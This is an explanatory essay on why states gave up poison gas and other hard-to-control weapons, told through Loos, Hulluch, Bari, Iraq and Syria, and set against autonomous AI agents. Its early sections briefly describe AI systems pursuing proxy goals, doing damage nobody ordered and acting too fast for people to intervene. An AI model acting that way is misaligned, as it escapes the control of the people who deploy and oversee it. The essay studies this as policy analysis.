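# Weapons States Gave Up Because They Could Not Control Them, and the Comparison with AI Agents

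## What it means for a weapon to be out of control, and why weapons are given up

Renunciation is a state's declared decision to stop holding or using a type of weapon, with or without a treaty. Over the past century, governments have renounced poison gas, biological weapons, anti-personnel landmines and many tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range and meant for the battlefield. Some of those governments cheated, and a few have since reversed their decisions. The decisions are still puzzling, because armies value weapons that work, and each of these worked well enough for some army to stockpile it. One explanation is that the states that owned these weapons could not control them.

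There are several competing explanations, and which one is right matters for AI. Companies and armed forces now build AI systems that act on their own for long periods, and these systems do not always do what their makers intended. If states have given up weapons because they could not control them, they might one day give up such AI systems for the same reason. The precedent is much weaker if they gave up the weapons for other reasons.

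### Five ways to lose control

A weapon is out of control when it or its effects go somewhere or do something the user did not intend, and the user cannot stop them. A stray shell is out of control for a few seconds, but the gunner can correct the next shot. The troubling weapons are those whose errors the user cannot correct at all, or cannot correct in time.

A weapon can get out of control in at least five ways. Its effects can drift, as when the wind turns and blows gas back over the trench it came from. They can spread, and a contagious disease released on an enemy army may reach civilians, neutral countries and eventually the country that released it. They can persist, as when a mine maims a farmer twenty years after the soldiers who laid it have gone. A weapon can also leave its owner's hands, and a nuclear warhead that thieves or mutineers take from a depot is just as powerful as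 before. Finally, a weapon can choose its own actions, so a machine ordered to clear the sky of enemy aircraft may select a target that no officer would have picked.

Blowback is harm that a weapon does to its user's own forces, population or territory. Persistence is a weapon's power to harm long after its user's purpose has passed. Custody is physical and legal possession of a weapon by people authorized to hold it. Lawyers call a weapon indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law of war requires.

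These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A commander can wait for a better wind, and an engineer can give a mine a timer. Custody requires guards and locks. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) recounts that during the Cold War the United States developed a device to prevent the unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons and shared it with the Soviet Union. The worry was about who had the warheads, since the warheads themselves behaved as their designers wished.

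Gas, microbes and mines follow physics and biology, and whoever holds a warhead can use it, but an autonomous machine chooses its own actions. Trager argues that autonomous weapons on opposing sides would have to be unpredictable to thwart each other, and that if the enemy cannot predict a system, its designers cannot either. Soldiers also surprise their commanders, but a commander has a better chance of guessing what a human will do than what a machine will do.

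Weapons have been able to fire without a human order for decades, and this alone has alarmed few people. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry*, Boyd, Conn and Trabucco (2025) point to the American Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's close-in guns, which can engage targets on their own once a crew has switched them on. Neither contains AI in the modern sense, and even catastrophic mistakes by such systems caused no worldwide concern over several decades. Newer systems differ because their makers give them a goal and a great deal of training instead of writing out the steps.

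### AI agents and alignment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites. When a program crashes, a chatbot can explain why, while an agent given the job opens the files, changes the code, runs the program and tries again. The military agent that Boyd and colleagues describe is ordered to establish air superiority, plans a series of tasks to do so and directs many other systems along the way. In both cases a person sets the goal but the agent chooses how to pursue it, and problems can start with those choices.

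Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. A system can depart from those intentions because it pursues a target that only roughly matches them. Trager gives the example of social media algorithms, which were designed to capture viewers' attention and may have driven political polarisation as a by-product. A system can also be unreliable. Conventional software returns the same output for the same input, whereas current military AI, as Boyd and colleagues explain, returns an output that is probably right, and it errs more often the further a situation is from the examples it learned from. War produces many unfamiliar situations. Agents could compound such failures because they act with more autonomy and leave people less chance to step in before the harm is done, according to the International AI Safety Report, as described in Inside Privacy's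 *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Most AI agents are not weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) likens AI, with its countless civilian uses, to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and notes that private industry and research organisations do most of the development. A comparison with gas or mines therefore has to cover both agents that direct weapons and agents built for ordinary work that cause damage nobody ordered.

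### Why states give weapons up

The simplest explanation for why states gave up these weapons is that the weapons were not very effective. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) surveyed attempts to regulate weapons from poison and the crossbow to the atomic bomb, and concluded that states have rarely given up an effective weapon for humanitarian reasons. Effectiveness is the first of six traits that, according to Watts, determine whether a weapon can be legally regulated. The others are its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes, how much it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety with the public.

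Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical weapons, yet the nuclear powers keep them while most of the world has given up chemical weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) attribute the difference to military value, but they do not think it explains everything. Chemical weapons are useful too, because the mere threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which restrict their view, breathing and aim. If usefulness were all that counted, they argue, many more states would use chemical weapons.

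A weapon's value also depends on what else is in the arsenal. A substitute is another weapon that does the same military job well enough to make the first one dispensable. Trager holds that the treaties against chemical and biological weapons came more easily because some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they already had. Watts similarly compares gas with incendiaries, which also reach soldiers in fortifications but without the delay, the residue or the same danger to friendly troops. States have accepted some limits on incendiaries but have refused to ban them. Whether a weapon is poor or merely replaceable affects which states we should expect to give it up. If substitutes are what count, a state without one will keep a weapon that its richer neighbours have given up.

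A third account is that a moral taboo restrains states. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that revulsion at chemical weapons has its own history, shaped by many chance events, and cannot be inferred from the properties of the gas. They reject low usefulness as a sufficient explanation because militaries never settled whether gas was useful, and assessed it favourably on many occasions. They also reject fear of retaliation as sufficient. Armies refrained from using gas in several wars in which the enemy could not have answered in kind, and the United States did not use it against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, where it would have been highly effective. Fear of retaliation also leaves unexplained why the prospect of gas should frighten a government more than the prospect of firebombing.

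The argument is strong evidence that usefulness does not explain everything, but weaker evidence that the taboo kept gas from being used. Generals can disagree about a weapon and the doubters can still win, in which case it goes unused because it is judged to have little value. The Pacific caves are also a less clear example than they seem, because the Americans could use flamethrowers there instead of gas. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, fairly cites that use to show how little logic there is in the stigma on gas.

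Legro instead emphasizes military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. The study compares Britain and Germany in the Second World War across three kinds of warfare that both governments at first wanted to limit: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. Accidents happened in all three, but restraint held only for gas. Legro argues that the German submarine arm and the Royal Air Force already believed in unrestricted attack and seized on incidents that seemed to justify it, while no service on either side wanted gas. The RAF did not want to give up bomb loads of high explosive and incendiaries for it, and the German army considered it a hindrance to fast armoured advance. So when a German raid on the Italian port of Bari in 1943 released mustard gas from an American supply ship, with heavy loss of life, the Allies tried to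 cover up the accident and did not retaliate. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro compares the same argument with explanations based on the balance of power and international norms.

The comparison is well designed because all three cases involve the same two enemies in the same war. It is weaker on where the culture came from. Many of the services' objections to gas were practical. It slowed troops down, clogged supply lines and depended on local weather. A service's dislike of a weapon for those reasons may only reflect its experience of how hard the weapon was to manage.

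Diplomacy played a part in nearly every case, sometimes as a cause and sometimes only to formalize a decision already made. Lamberth and Scharre argue that restraint lasts when the rules are simple, militaries are able to follow them, each side can check the other's compliance, and few countries have to agree. States comply mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties help governments coordinate but are not essential. Lamberth and Scharre report that Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet on its own initiative in the First World War, after hearing that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers who carried it.

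Loss of control can also break bargains of this kind. Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities until August 1940, when German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, and the mutual restraint ended. Lamberth and Scharre take the episode to show that a rule is hard to keep if forces can break it by mistake. Legro would answer that the mistake mattered only because the RAF was ready to exploit it, and the silence after Bari supports that reading.

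None of these writers treats lack of control as a separate reason for giving up a weapon. They include it under other reasons. Watts counts the danger of blowback among the things that made gas and biological weapons ineffective, and Price and Tannenwald mention the wind as one complication in the long debate over whether gas was useful. Scharre and Lamberth treat indiscriminate effects as part of what makes a weapon horrific. O'Connell, whose writing on the history of arms Watts draws on, finds that professional soldiers prefer predictability, which would make control a matter of culture.

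Poor control is often a form of low military value, because an officer who cannot predict where gas will go cannot plan an attack around it. But a poorly controlled weapon can also be as powerful as ever, like a warhead in a badly guarded depot, and its owner may still want to get rid of it.

Most forecasters think states will probably keep weapons that choose their own actions. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied the six traits and thought specific regulation unlikely in the near term, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. Boyd and colleagues expect no military to do without AI-enabled systems, even though the systems are so unreliable that armies must keep people at the controls, sometimes to the point where the machine hinders more than it helps. Trabucco, a legal scholar writing in the same collection, considers AI weapons too diffuse to ban outright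 but too consequential to ignore.

### Telling the explanations apart

Four questions help to separate these explanations in a given case, and the first is what the decision-makers said in private. A government that renounces a weapon will usually speak of humanity in public, while its staff papers may be about the wind, the budget or a better bomb. Private papers are slanted too, since officials pitch their arguments to the minister who will read them, but at least they were not written to win public approval.

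If a state had a substitute for a weapon, it lost little by giving the weapon up, and even a mild worry about control could have been enough to persuade it. Giving up a hard-to-control weapon is much better evidence that control mattered when the state had nothing to replace it with.

A state that gave up a weapon even though engineers could fix its fault probably had a reason other than the fault. Control was more likely the real objection if the state kept the weapon once the fault was fixed.

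A weapon's physical failings are much the same for every state that owns it, so they cannot by themselves explain why one government gives it up and another does not. Wind makes gas hard to control for any government that uses it, but Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria still used gas on its own people, as Scharre and Lamberth observe, without fear of retribution.

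## Poison gas in the First World War and the turn against it

The German army was the first to use lethal gas on a large scale, and it used the gas in the form that was hardest to control. In the spring of 1915 its soldiers carried thousands of steel cylinders of chlorine into their front trenches near Ypres, in Belgium, and waited for the wind to blow towards the enemy. Their commanders had first planned to fire the gas in shells, which would have put a known quantity in a chosen place. The Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare* attributes the change to a severe shortage of shells.

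A cylinder attack needed a wind strong enough to push the cloud across no man's land, light enough to keep it together, and steady in direction until the cloud had passed. Chlorine is heavier than air and sinks into trenches and dugouts, so generals facing deep fortifications wanted it, but it would sink into their own trenches just as readily if the wind turned.

The Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 outlawed chemical weapons but did little to stop them. Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, notes that Germany, France and Britain all signed but still carried out research before the war. When the front settled into trenches, gas was one of the few ideas anyone had for breaking through.

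The gas attack at Ypres on 22 April 1915 opened a gap in the French line, and the Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns. They could not exploit the gap because Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German general staff, had thought of the attack mainly as a diversion and had no reserves ready. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army on the Western Front, worried that the Allies would get more use out of gas than Germany once they had their own, because the prevailing wind there is westerly. The Allies did use it more: of roughly 220 cloud attacks during the war, the British made 150, the Germans 50 and the French 20.

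### Loos

The British first attacked with gas at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915. Sir Douglas Haig, whose First Army was to make the attack, disliked the ground and had too few heavy guns for so wide a front. Gas was supposed to make up for the shortage. After watching a successful trial in August, Haig decided that the attack should not go ahead without gas. But he could not wait for good weather, because the battle was part of a larger French offensive, which the French had already postponed more than once.

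*The Battle of Loos, 1915* puts the quantity of gas at 5,100 cylinders, holding 140 tons of chlorine. Charles Foulkes, the engineer officer in charge of the gas troops, had planned for 5,500 cylinders and 150 tons.

The Long, Long Trail, a history of the British Army in the war, reports that Haig confirmed the attack at nine in the evening, when the forecast of a westerly wind was improving. By three in the morning the wind was slowing and shifting to the south, though it might pick up after sunrise, and he set the gas release for 5.50. At 5.15 the wind had strengthened only slightly, and he told his units to carry on. Foulkes wrote in his diary that the air was almost calm and very unfavourable for gas, but that the battle could not be postponed.

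The effect of the gas varied along the British line. On the right the cloud moved well, and Londoners of the 47th Division were in the first German trenches before the defenders understood what was happening. Next to them the gas lingered and delayed the Scots of the 15th Division, who still captured the village of Loos. Further north it drifted into the trenches where the 1st Division was waiting to attack. On part of the 9th Division's front it settled behind the troops, and German shells then burst some of the cylinders and released more.

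The worst case was on the far left, beside the La Bassée canal. An engineer officer there judged the wind so poor that he would not take responsibility for releasing the gas. His brigade headquarters ordered him to go ahead. The order took time to arrive, so the release began ten minutes late. The gas put 130 men of one battalion out of action before they could leave their trench.

The usual figure for British losses to British gas is 2,632. Albert Palazzo, a historian of the British gas effort, gives 2,639 casualties and seven deaths for the first three days of the battle. His total is exactly seven higher, so it probably includes the dead. The National Army Museum also puts the number at around 2,600 and says that very few died. Besides the wind, leaking pipe connections and the gas troops' limited training contributed to these losses, and a number of soldiers pulled off their stifling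 flannel hoods while walking through the cloud.

Loos is the standard example of blowback, but the British suffered about 59,000 casualties there in three weeks, and their own gas caused fewer than one in twenty of them and almost none of the deaths. German machine guns and uncut wire accounted for the rest. A general looking at those figures in October 1915 had little reason to conclude that gas was too dangerous to the side using it, though he had good reason to want better pipes and a better way of getting the gas across.

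### Hulluch

Seven months later and about a mile to the north, the Germans had a worse accident of the same kind. They had installed around 7,400 gas cylinders opposite the village of Hulluch, and on 27 April 1916 they released gas against the 16th (Irish) Division with considerable effect. One Bavarian regiment did not release its gas that day because the wind might have carried it over a neighbouring German division.

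On 29 April higher command ordered the same regiment to release its gas. The winds were again unfavourable, and the local commanders objected, but their superiors overruled them. The cloud drifted over the British lines, then came back. The German pioneers at the cylinders could not shut off the flow immediately, and many of the infantry around them were not wearing masks. British gunners and riflemen fired on the Germans who ran. Royal Irish's *16th (Irish) Division Gassed, Battle of Hulluch*, a regimental account, confirms that the change of wind wrecked the attack and caused many German casualties.

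The number of German gas casualties is uncertain. The regiment recorded 286, of whom 163 died. A later estimate for all the German units involved is about 1,500. Samuel Auld, a British gas officer, wrote that captured papers showed 1,100 German deaths, but a French intelligence summary from the time gives 1,100 as the number of casualties in the division, so Auld may have mistaken casualties for deaths. According to Auld, the same papers described a Berlin inquiry that examined 800 masks collected from the victims and found a third of them defective.

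The gas attacks at Loos and Hulluch both went wrong after an officer near the cylinders warned of the danger and a headquarters further back, with a timetable to keep, told him to proceed. The wind was unpredictable over a day but fairly easy to judge at the moment of release, so a stricter rule that let the man at the cylinder refuse would have prevented much of the harm. Gas seemed harder to control than it was, partly because of a fault in how armies gave orders.

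### From cylinders to shells

Both sides kept using gas after these accidents, including from cylinders. The Germans made cloud attacks on the British until August 1916 and on the French until July 1917. The British replaced the leaky connections and kept using cylinders to the end of the war, partly because the west wind favoured them and partly because they too were short of shells. In 1918 they began bringing cylinders up by rail and pulling their own infantry out of the front line before opening them. This exposed fewer British soldiers to the gas but gave the British no more control over it.

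The larger change was a return to the original German idea of putting gas into shells. Artillery could place gas on a chosen target and depended much less on the weather. The British also developed the Livens projector, a simple tube that threw a canister of gas into the enemy's trenches and was dug into the ground in large numbers. They fired more than 2,300 of them together at the opening of the battle of Arras in April 1917. By 1918 British gas troops were attacking in all wind conditions, including calm air. A Legion Magazine article on Canadian troops and gas also contrasts the clouds of 1915, which often blew back on the side that released them, with the better-controlled weapons of 1917.

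Once armies could aim gas, they used far more of it. By the Armistice, gas shells made up about half of the ammunition fired by German guns, 35% of the French total, a quarter of the British and a fifth of the American. Artillery delivered about 85% of the war's toxic gas and caused about the same share of gas casualties. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* puts the main powers' gas output at more than 200,000 tons. All of them planned to fire still more gas shells in 1919.

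Gas remained somewhat unpredictable even with better aim. In July 1917 the Germans introduced two new kinds of gas shell. Jones concludes from them, in *The Gas Attack at Caporetto, 24th October 1917*, that nobody could predict how chemical weapons would behave in the field. One kind, meant to defeat the British mask, failed. The other contained mustard gas, which burned through clothing and took hours to show its effects. In three weeks it caused over 14,000 British casualties, more than all earlier gas attacks on the British combined.

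Mustard gas also stayed where it fell, for days in some places. The wind now mattered less, but an army that contaminated a piece of ground could not safely cross it. This was a problem for attackers who wanted to move fast, but not for defenders, and the Germans used the gas in 1918 to close off ground to the advancing Allies. French casualty figures from that year suggest that the effect of gas depended heavily on movement. Gas caused only 3% and 8% of the losses in one French army group during two rapid retreats, but 40% when the fighting came to a standstill around Kemmel, in Flanders.

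Gas caused roughly 1.3 million casualties and 90,000 deaths during the war. It accounted for about one in a hundred military deaths and a somewhat larger share of the wounded. Gas casualties also became much less likely to die as the war went on. In the German cloud attacks on the British between December 1915 and August 1916, nearly a quarter of the gas casualties died. From July 1917 to the end of the war, British clearing stations admitted about 161,000 gas casualties, 1,859 of whom died, or just over 1%. The later figure excludes men who died before reaching a station, but better masks and the switch to mustard gas account for most of the fall.

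These figures support two opposite verdicts, and officers and historians have argued for both ever since. Foulkes believed that gas might have been decisive in 1919. The historian L. F. Haber, whose father, the chemist Fritz Haber, had led the German gas effort, called it a failure because it was unpredictable, masks blunted it, and it complicated the war without changing it. Sir James Edmonds, the British official historian, wrote in 1947 that gas had made war uncomfortable to no purpose, and that nobody had used it between 1939 and 1945. He had been much more favourable in a volume published ten years earlier. His later judgement looks like hindsight, shaped partly by the restraint of the Second World War, so using it to explain that restraint would be circular.

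The record of 1915 to 1918 fits poorly with the idea that states gave up gas because they could not control it. Armies had the least control over gas in the first eighteen months, and they responded by improving the weapon and ordering more. They moved from cylinders to shells and projectors, which were a good substitute, but kept using gas.

### The Geneva Protocol

Governments restricted gas by treaty after the war, when it was easier to control than it had ever been. The peace treaty of 1919 forbade Germany to have chemical weapons. On 17 June 1925, governments meeting in Geneva signed a protocol that banned the use of poisonous gases in war and extended the ban to bacteriological methods. The preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that civilised opinion condemned gas, and does not mention the wind or any other difficulty in controlling it.

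Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, point out that the Protocol did not cover research, production, possession or transfer, and had no means of checking or enforcing compliance. A state could therefore stockpile mustard gas without violating it, a gap that governments closed only with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

France, Britain and the Soviet Union, among the most important parties to the Protocol, narrowed it further by attaching reservations, which are formal statements limiting what a state accepts. They would be bound only towards other parties, and no longer bound towards an enemy that used gas itself. In effect, they promised other parties only that they would not use gas first. Because each government kept the right to retaliate with gas, each also had a reason to keep gas weapons.

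The United States signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. The army's Chemical Warfare Service, the chemical industry and veterans' organisations all lobbied against the treaty, and in 1926 the Senate dropped it without a vote. Their main argument was that gas was more humane than high explosive, and they could cite the low death rate among gas casualties in 1918. Revulsion at gas was strong in the 1920s but not universal, and soldiers who had been through gas attacks were on both sides of the debate.

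A ban can also draw attention to the weapons it forbids. Grunden and Tuovinen relate that Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who founded Japan's biological weapons programme, read the Japanese delegation's report on the Protocol and concluded that weapons must be worth having if they were worth prohibiting.

Italy, which had ratified the Protocol, used mustard gas against Ethiopian forces from 1935. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used chemical weapons in China more than 2,000 times, according to Grunden and Tuovinen. No Japanese leader stood trial for these attacks after the war. The American authorities decided not to bring charges over gas, because an investigation might have exposed the immunity they had granted Ishii and his staff in return for their research data.

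### Why Europe's armies held back after 1939

Given that record, most governments expected gas to be used in the next European war. They made large amounts of it and issued masks to their troops, and Britain also gave them to civilians. But the main powers in Europe fought the Second World War for almost six years without using gas against each other on the battlefield.

Fear of retaliation fits the pattern best. Italy and Japan used gas against enemies who could not respond in kind, while Germany and Britain, which could retaliate against each other, held back. Germany did so even though it had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. Its chemists had discovered tabun and sarin, which were far more lethal than any gas from the previous war, but its experts wrongly assumed that the Allies had found them too. Grunden and Tuovinen think Hitler was more likely restrained by fear of retaliation or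 practical obstacles than by his own gassing in 1918, which accounts often mention. A moral objection to gas was not the reason, since, as they observe, his government was using it to murder people in death camps throughout this period.

British decisions support the same conclusion. In 1940, with much of the army's equipment lost at Dunkirk, Britain prepared to use gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches. Doing so would have broken the Protocol and released gas within a few miles of British towns. Neither the taboo nor the risk of blowback stopped the plan. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London, Winston Churchill told his chiefs of staff that it was absurd to consider morality in the matter and asked for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would benefit Britain. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate, and Churchill reluctantly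 gave way.

The problem with this explanation is that the victims of Italy and Japan lacked good masks as well as gas of their own. Italy may have used gas in Ethiopia because it would work there, and Germany may have held back against Britain because British masks would have made gas ineffective. But masks alone do not explain the restraint. British and German soldiers had good masks in 1918, and their enemies fired more gas at them than ever, because fighting in a mask was itself a handicap. Masks lowered the reward for starting a gas war, so a fairly modest fear of retaliation was enough to prevent one.

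Lack of preparation explains why gas went unused early in the Second World War better than it explains the later years. The American Chemical Warfare Service had a budget of $2 million in 1940 and more than $1 billion two years later. By 1943 the Allies could have waged gas warfare on a large scale. But Legro found that no armed service was asking for gas by then, and no government had run so short of other weapons that it needed to overrule the services.

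The taboo probably mattered more in Washington than in Berlin or London. President Roosevelt detested gas and publicly promised that the United States would use it only if an enemy used it first. Such promises made the rule clear to everyone, which made retaliation easier to predict. But the taboo did not protect the Ethiopians or the Chinese, and it is hard to find a case in the European war where it alone stopped a government that wanted to use gas.

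The unpredictability of gas was only a weak direct cause of the turn against it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, where the weather was no more predictable than in France, and armies in the First World War had used gas most heavily after they had largely stopped relying on the wind to carry it. Unpredictability mattered indirectly, because the memory of Loos, the contaminated ground and the days spent waiting for a breeze had left many professional officers unenthusiastic about gas. This helps to explain why the services did not ask for it. The uncertainty that still frightened governments was over the enemy's response, which they could neither predict nor stop once it had begun.

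### Bari

The deadliest release of gas on the Allied side in Europe came from the Allies' own weapons. In 1943 the American ship *John Harvey* arrived at Bari, a port in southern Italy, with a secret cargo of about 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the Allies hoped never to use but wanted at hand in case Germany used gas first. On the night of 2 December German bombers raided the crowded harbour and sank 17 ships. The *John Harvey* blew up, and mustard gas mixed with the oil on the water where survivors were swimming.

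The men on board who knew about the cargo died in the explosion. Doctors ashore did not know what had injured their patients and left them for hours in clothes soaked with the mixture. More than 600 servicemen and merchant seamen needed treatment for mustard gas, and 83 of them died. Nobody counted the civilians who were exposed in the town.

The Allies lost control of the bombs at Bari by storing them within reach of enemy aircraft, then made the harm worse by keeping the cargo secret from the people who would have to treat the victims. The bombs had no technical fault, and the wind had little effect on the outcome. The accident killed many times more Allied servicemen than the blowback at Loos, but it did not persuade the Allies to give up their gas. When word of it got out early in 1944, the American chiefs of staff admitted what had happened and repeated that the United States would use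 gas only in retaliation, which was why the bombs had been in Bari.

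## Iraq and Syria: chemical weapons used in spite of the wind

Iraq had at least as much reason as the British at Loos to distrust gas, because its own gas drifted over its troops more than once during its war with Iran in the 1980s. It kept using gas until the war ended. The Wilson Center's *Part I*, the first of a three-part history based on captured Iraqi records, reports that Iraq later declared to United Nations inspectors that it had used 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 600 tons of sarin and 140 tons of tabun between 1983 and 1988. Anyone who thinks that states give up weapons they cannot control has to explain why Iraq kept using gas and why Syria later went back to chlorine, the gas used in 1915.

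### Iraq's war with Iran

Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in September 1980 and expected to win in five days. By 1982 his army was on the defensive. Iraq had better weapons, but Iran had many more men and sent them forward in massed charges, some of them unarmed boys. Iraq had started a chemical weapons programme in the early 1970s, and it could now use the weapons against these charges. In a February 1984 press release quoted in the Wilson Center's *Part II*, Iraq announced that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide".

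The CIA's declassified assessment *Iran-Iraq* (1986) traces how Iraq's use of gas grew. Iraq first used mustard gas in August 1983, in a small quantity. That November it used much more, which caused several hundred casualties and helped stop an Iranian attack. On 17 March 1984 it used tabun, the first use of a nerve agent in a conventional battle. In these years Iraq mostly used gas to break up Iranian offensives and support its own counterattacks.

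The CIA's analysts thought the results were poor. Iraqi units had used gas when the wind was blowing towards them. Iran made most of its gains in the rainy season, so Iraq had to use gas in unsuitable weather. Its pilots, anxious not to lose their aircraft, bombed from too high. In February and March 1986 Iraqi gas caused about 8,000 Iranian casualties but did not stop the Iranian advance. The analysts expected Iraq to get only slightly better at using gas, and doubted that it would do much to decide the war. They still expected Iraq to keep using gas, because it had done Iraq so little political harm.

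It is unknown how many Iraqis were injured by their own gas. The Wilson Center's *Part III* mentions gas blowing back over Iraqi positions, leaking munitions, and accidents while loading bombs onto aircraft. It says it is safe to assume that Iraqi gas hurt far more Iraqi soldiers than Iranian gas did. A UN team that visited Iran in 1986 met Iraqi prisoners of war whom Iraqi mustard gas had hit by mistake.

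The Iraqi army knew that its soldiers were afraid of gas. Iranian tear gas may have caused some of the fear, and Iraqi accidents the rest. In June 1985 the army gassed one of its own regiments in a drill meant to overcome what an Iraqi document called a psychological barrier.

Iraqi practice improved more than the CIA had forecast. In the last years of the war, Iraqi infantry in protective suits routinely advanced on Iranian positions straight after a gas attack. Because Iraq now planned gas into its own offensives, it could choose the day instead of waiting for Iran to attack in the rain. Control was still imperfect. Iraq retook the Fao peninsula, at the head of the Gulf, in April 1988, but Ra'ad al-Hamdani, a Republican Guard general, later acknowledged that the wind had carried Iraqi gas back over Iraqi lines there. About ten days after the battle, American intelligence staff were circulating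 a memorandum titled *Iraq -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical Warfare* (1988), and in July a UN team confirmed that use was increasing.

### What gas did for Iraq in 1988

Iraq used gas before four offensives in 1988. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, drawing on *Foreign Policy* magazine's reading of declassified files, reports that the CIA estimated Iranian deaths in each at between "hundreds" and "thousands". The agency could not be more exact because it had no access to Iranian officials or documents.

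After the American invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, the team sent to look for Saddam's weapons, concluded that he believed chemical weapons had halted Iran's ground offensives and saved his regime several times. This is hard to reconcile with the CIA's low opinion of them in 1986, but the CIA was writing before Iraq changed its methods. Iraq also had other advantages by 1988. The United States was supplying it with intelligence on Iranian forces, knowing that Iraq would respond with gas, and Iran had been at war for almost eight years. Nobody can separate the effect of gas from these advantages. But Saddam's belief matters more than its accuracy in explaining why Iraq kept gas, because a ruler who thinks a weapon has saved him will tolerate a lot of drift in the wind.

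Estimates of the total harm to Iran differ widely. About 100,000 Iranians were exposed to gas, according to medical researchers cited by the Wilson Center, and nearly 30,000 were still under medical follow-up more than three decades later. The Dupuy Institute's *Iranian Chemical Casualties In The Iran-Iraq War* (2018) collects other figures. A short British article gives 5,000 Iranian troops killed by gas and 40,000 to 50,000 injured. In 1996 the head of an Iranian foundation for the victims claimed that 25,000 soldiers were "martyred" (presumably killed) in a handful of operations. Iran had an interest in a high number, and some counts include everyone exposed while others include only the wounded or the dead. The injured certainly numbered in the tens of thousands, but the number of deaths is uncertain by a factor of five.

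In March 1988, in the worst single attack, Iraqi forces gassed Iraqi citizens in Halabja, a Kurdish town in the north of the country. By Iranian figures, more than 5,500 people died, while a Kurdish researcher later established that at least 3,200 residents had died, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*. Soon afterwards American officials began to suggest that Iran was to blame. The claim helped justify continued support for Iraq, but the captured records make it very hard to believe. Iraqi military intelligence had every reason to record an Iranian gas attack on Halabja, but its files contain no attempt to blame Iran for one.

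On 25 August 1988, days after the ceasefire with Iran, Iraq began another offensive in the Kurdish north. Peter Galbraith and Christopher Van Hollen, who reported on it for the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, found overwhelming evidence that Iraq had used gas on civilians. According to refugees, gas and other operations caused thousands of civilian casualties. Iraq aimed to break the Kurdish insurgency, and Galbraith and Van Hollen judged that the offensive was working.

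### Why Iran could not stop it

Iran tried both diplomacy and retaliation. At its request, the UN Secretary-General sent investigators in 1984, 1986 and 1987, and three more times in 1988. The first team confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun within days of arriving. The United States condemned Iraq in 1984 and tightened its controls on chemical exports. But Iraq had done most of its buying between 1980 and 1984, when hardly anyone was checking. The new controls hindered Iran more, because it had only just begun its own programme, and they made it harder for Iran to threaten retaliation in kind.

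Iran's ambassador to the UN threatened a chemical attack in 1984, but little came of the threat for three years. Iraqi intelligence recorded six Iranian attacks with mustard gas between April 1987 and May 1988, and a few with other chemicals. Jean Pascal Zanders, who has studied the Iranian programme for decades, argues that a few munitions do not amount to a capacity for chemical warfare. Iraq's analysts were worried, though, and warned in one assessment that Iran was likely to use chemical weapons against Iraqi cities, especially Baghdad. By then Iraq was relying heavily on gas and Iran had very little, so the worry was not enough to change Iraqi policy.

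In *Chemical Weapons in the Middle East*, Carus (1988) counted six states in the region, including Syria, that could wage chemical war. Ten years earlier, only two had more than limited capabilities. Carus blamed the spread on Iraq's example.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments agreed on a much stronger ban soon after the war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must declare what they have, destroy it, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty allows no reservations, so members may not keep gas for retaliation, which parties to the Geneva Protocol could do.

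The treaty defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Chlorine is used to purify water and make plastics, so no government could ban it, but a member state that uses it to poison people breaks the treaty. The treaty also allows police to use tear gas against rioters but prohibits its use as a method of warfare.

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members of the Convention had declared up to then, and by 2026 the Convention had 193 members. Measured by declared weapons, it is among the most successful disarmament treaties. But it relies on members to declare their weapons honestly, which Syria did not do.

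### Syria

In August 2013 Bashar al-Assad's forces fired sarin into Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, declared 1,300 tons of chemicals at 26 locations, and let international teams remove them.

*Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) counts at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war, about 90% of them after the attack on Ghouta. It attributes about 98% of the attacks to Assad's side and the rest to the Islamic State group. The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, produced the study after spending two years checking reports of gas attacks with Syrian and international partners. GPPi later raised the count to 349, out of 519 reports it had examined by May 2020. It rejected or left unconfirmed about a third of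 the reports, which makes the rest somewhat more credible, but the lowest grade it accepts, "credibly substantiated", is a weaker standard than a court would want.

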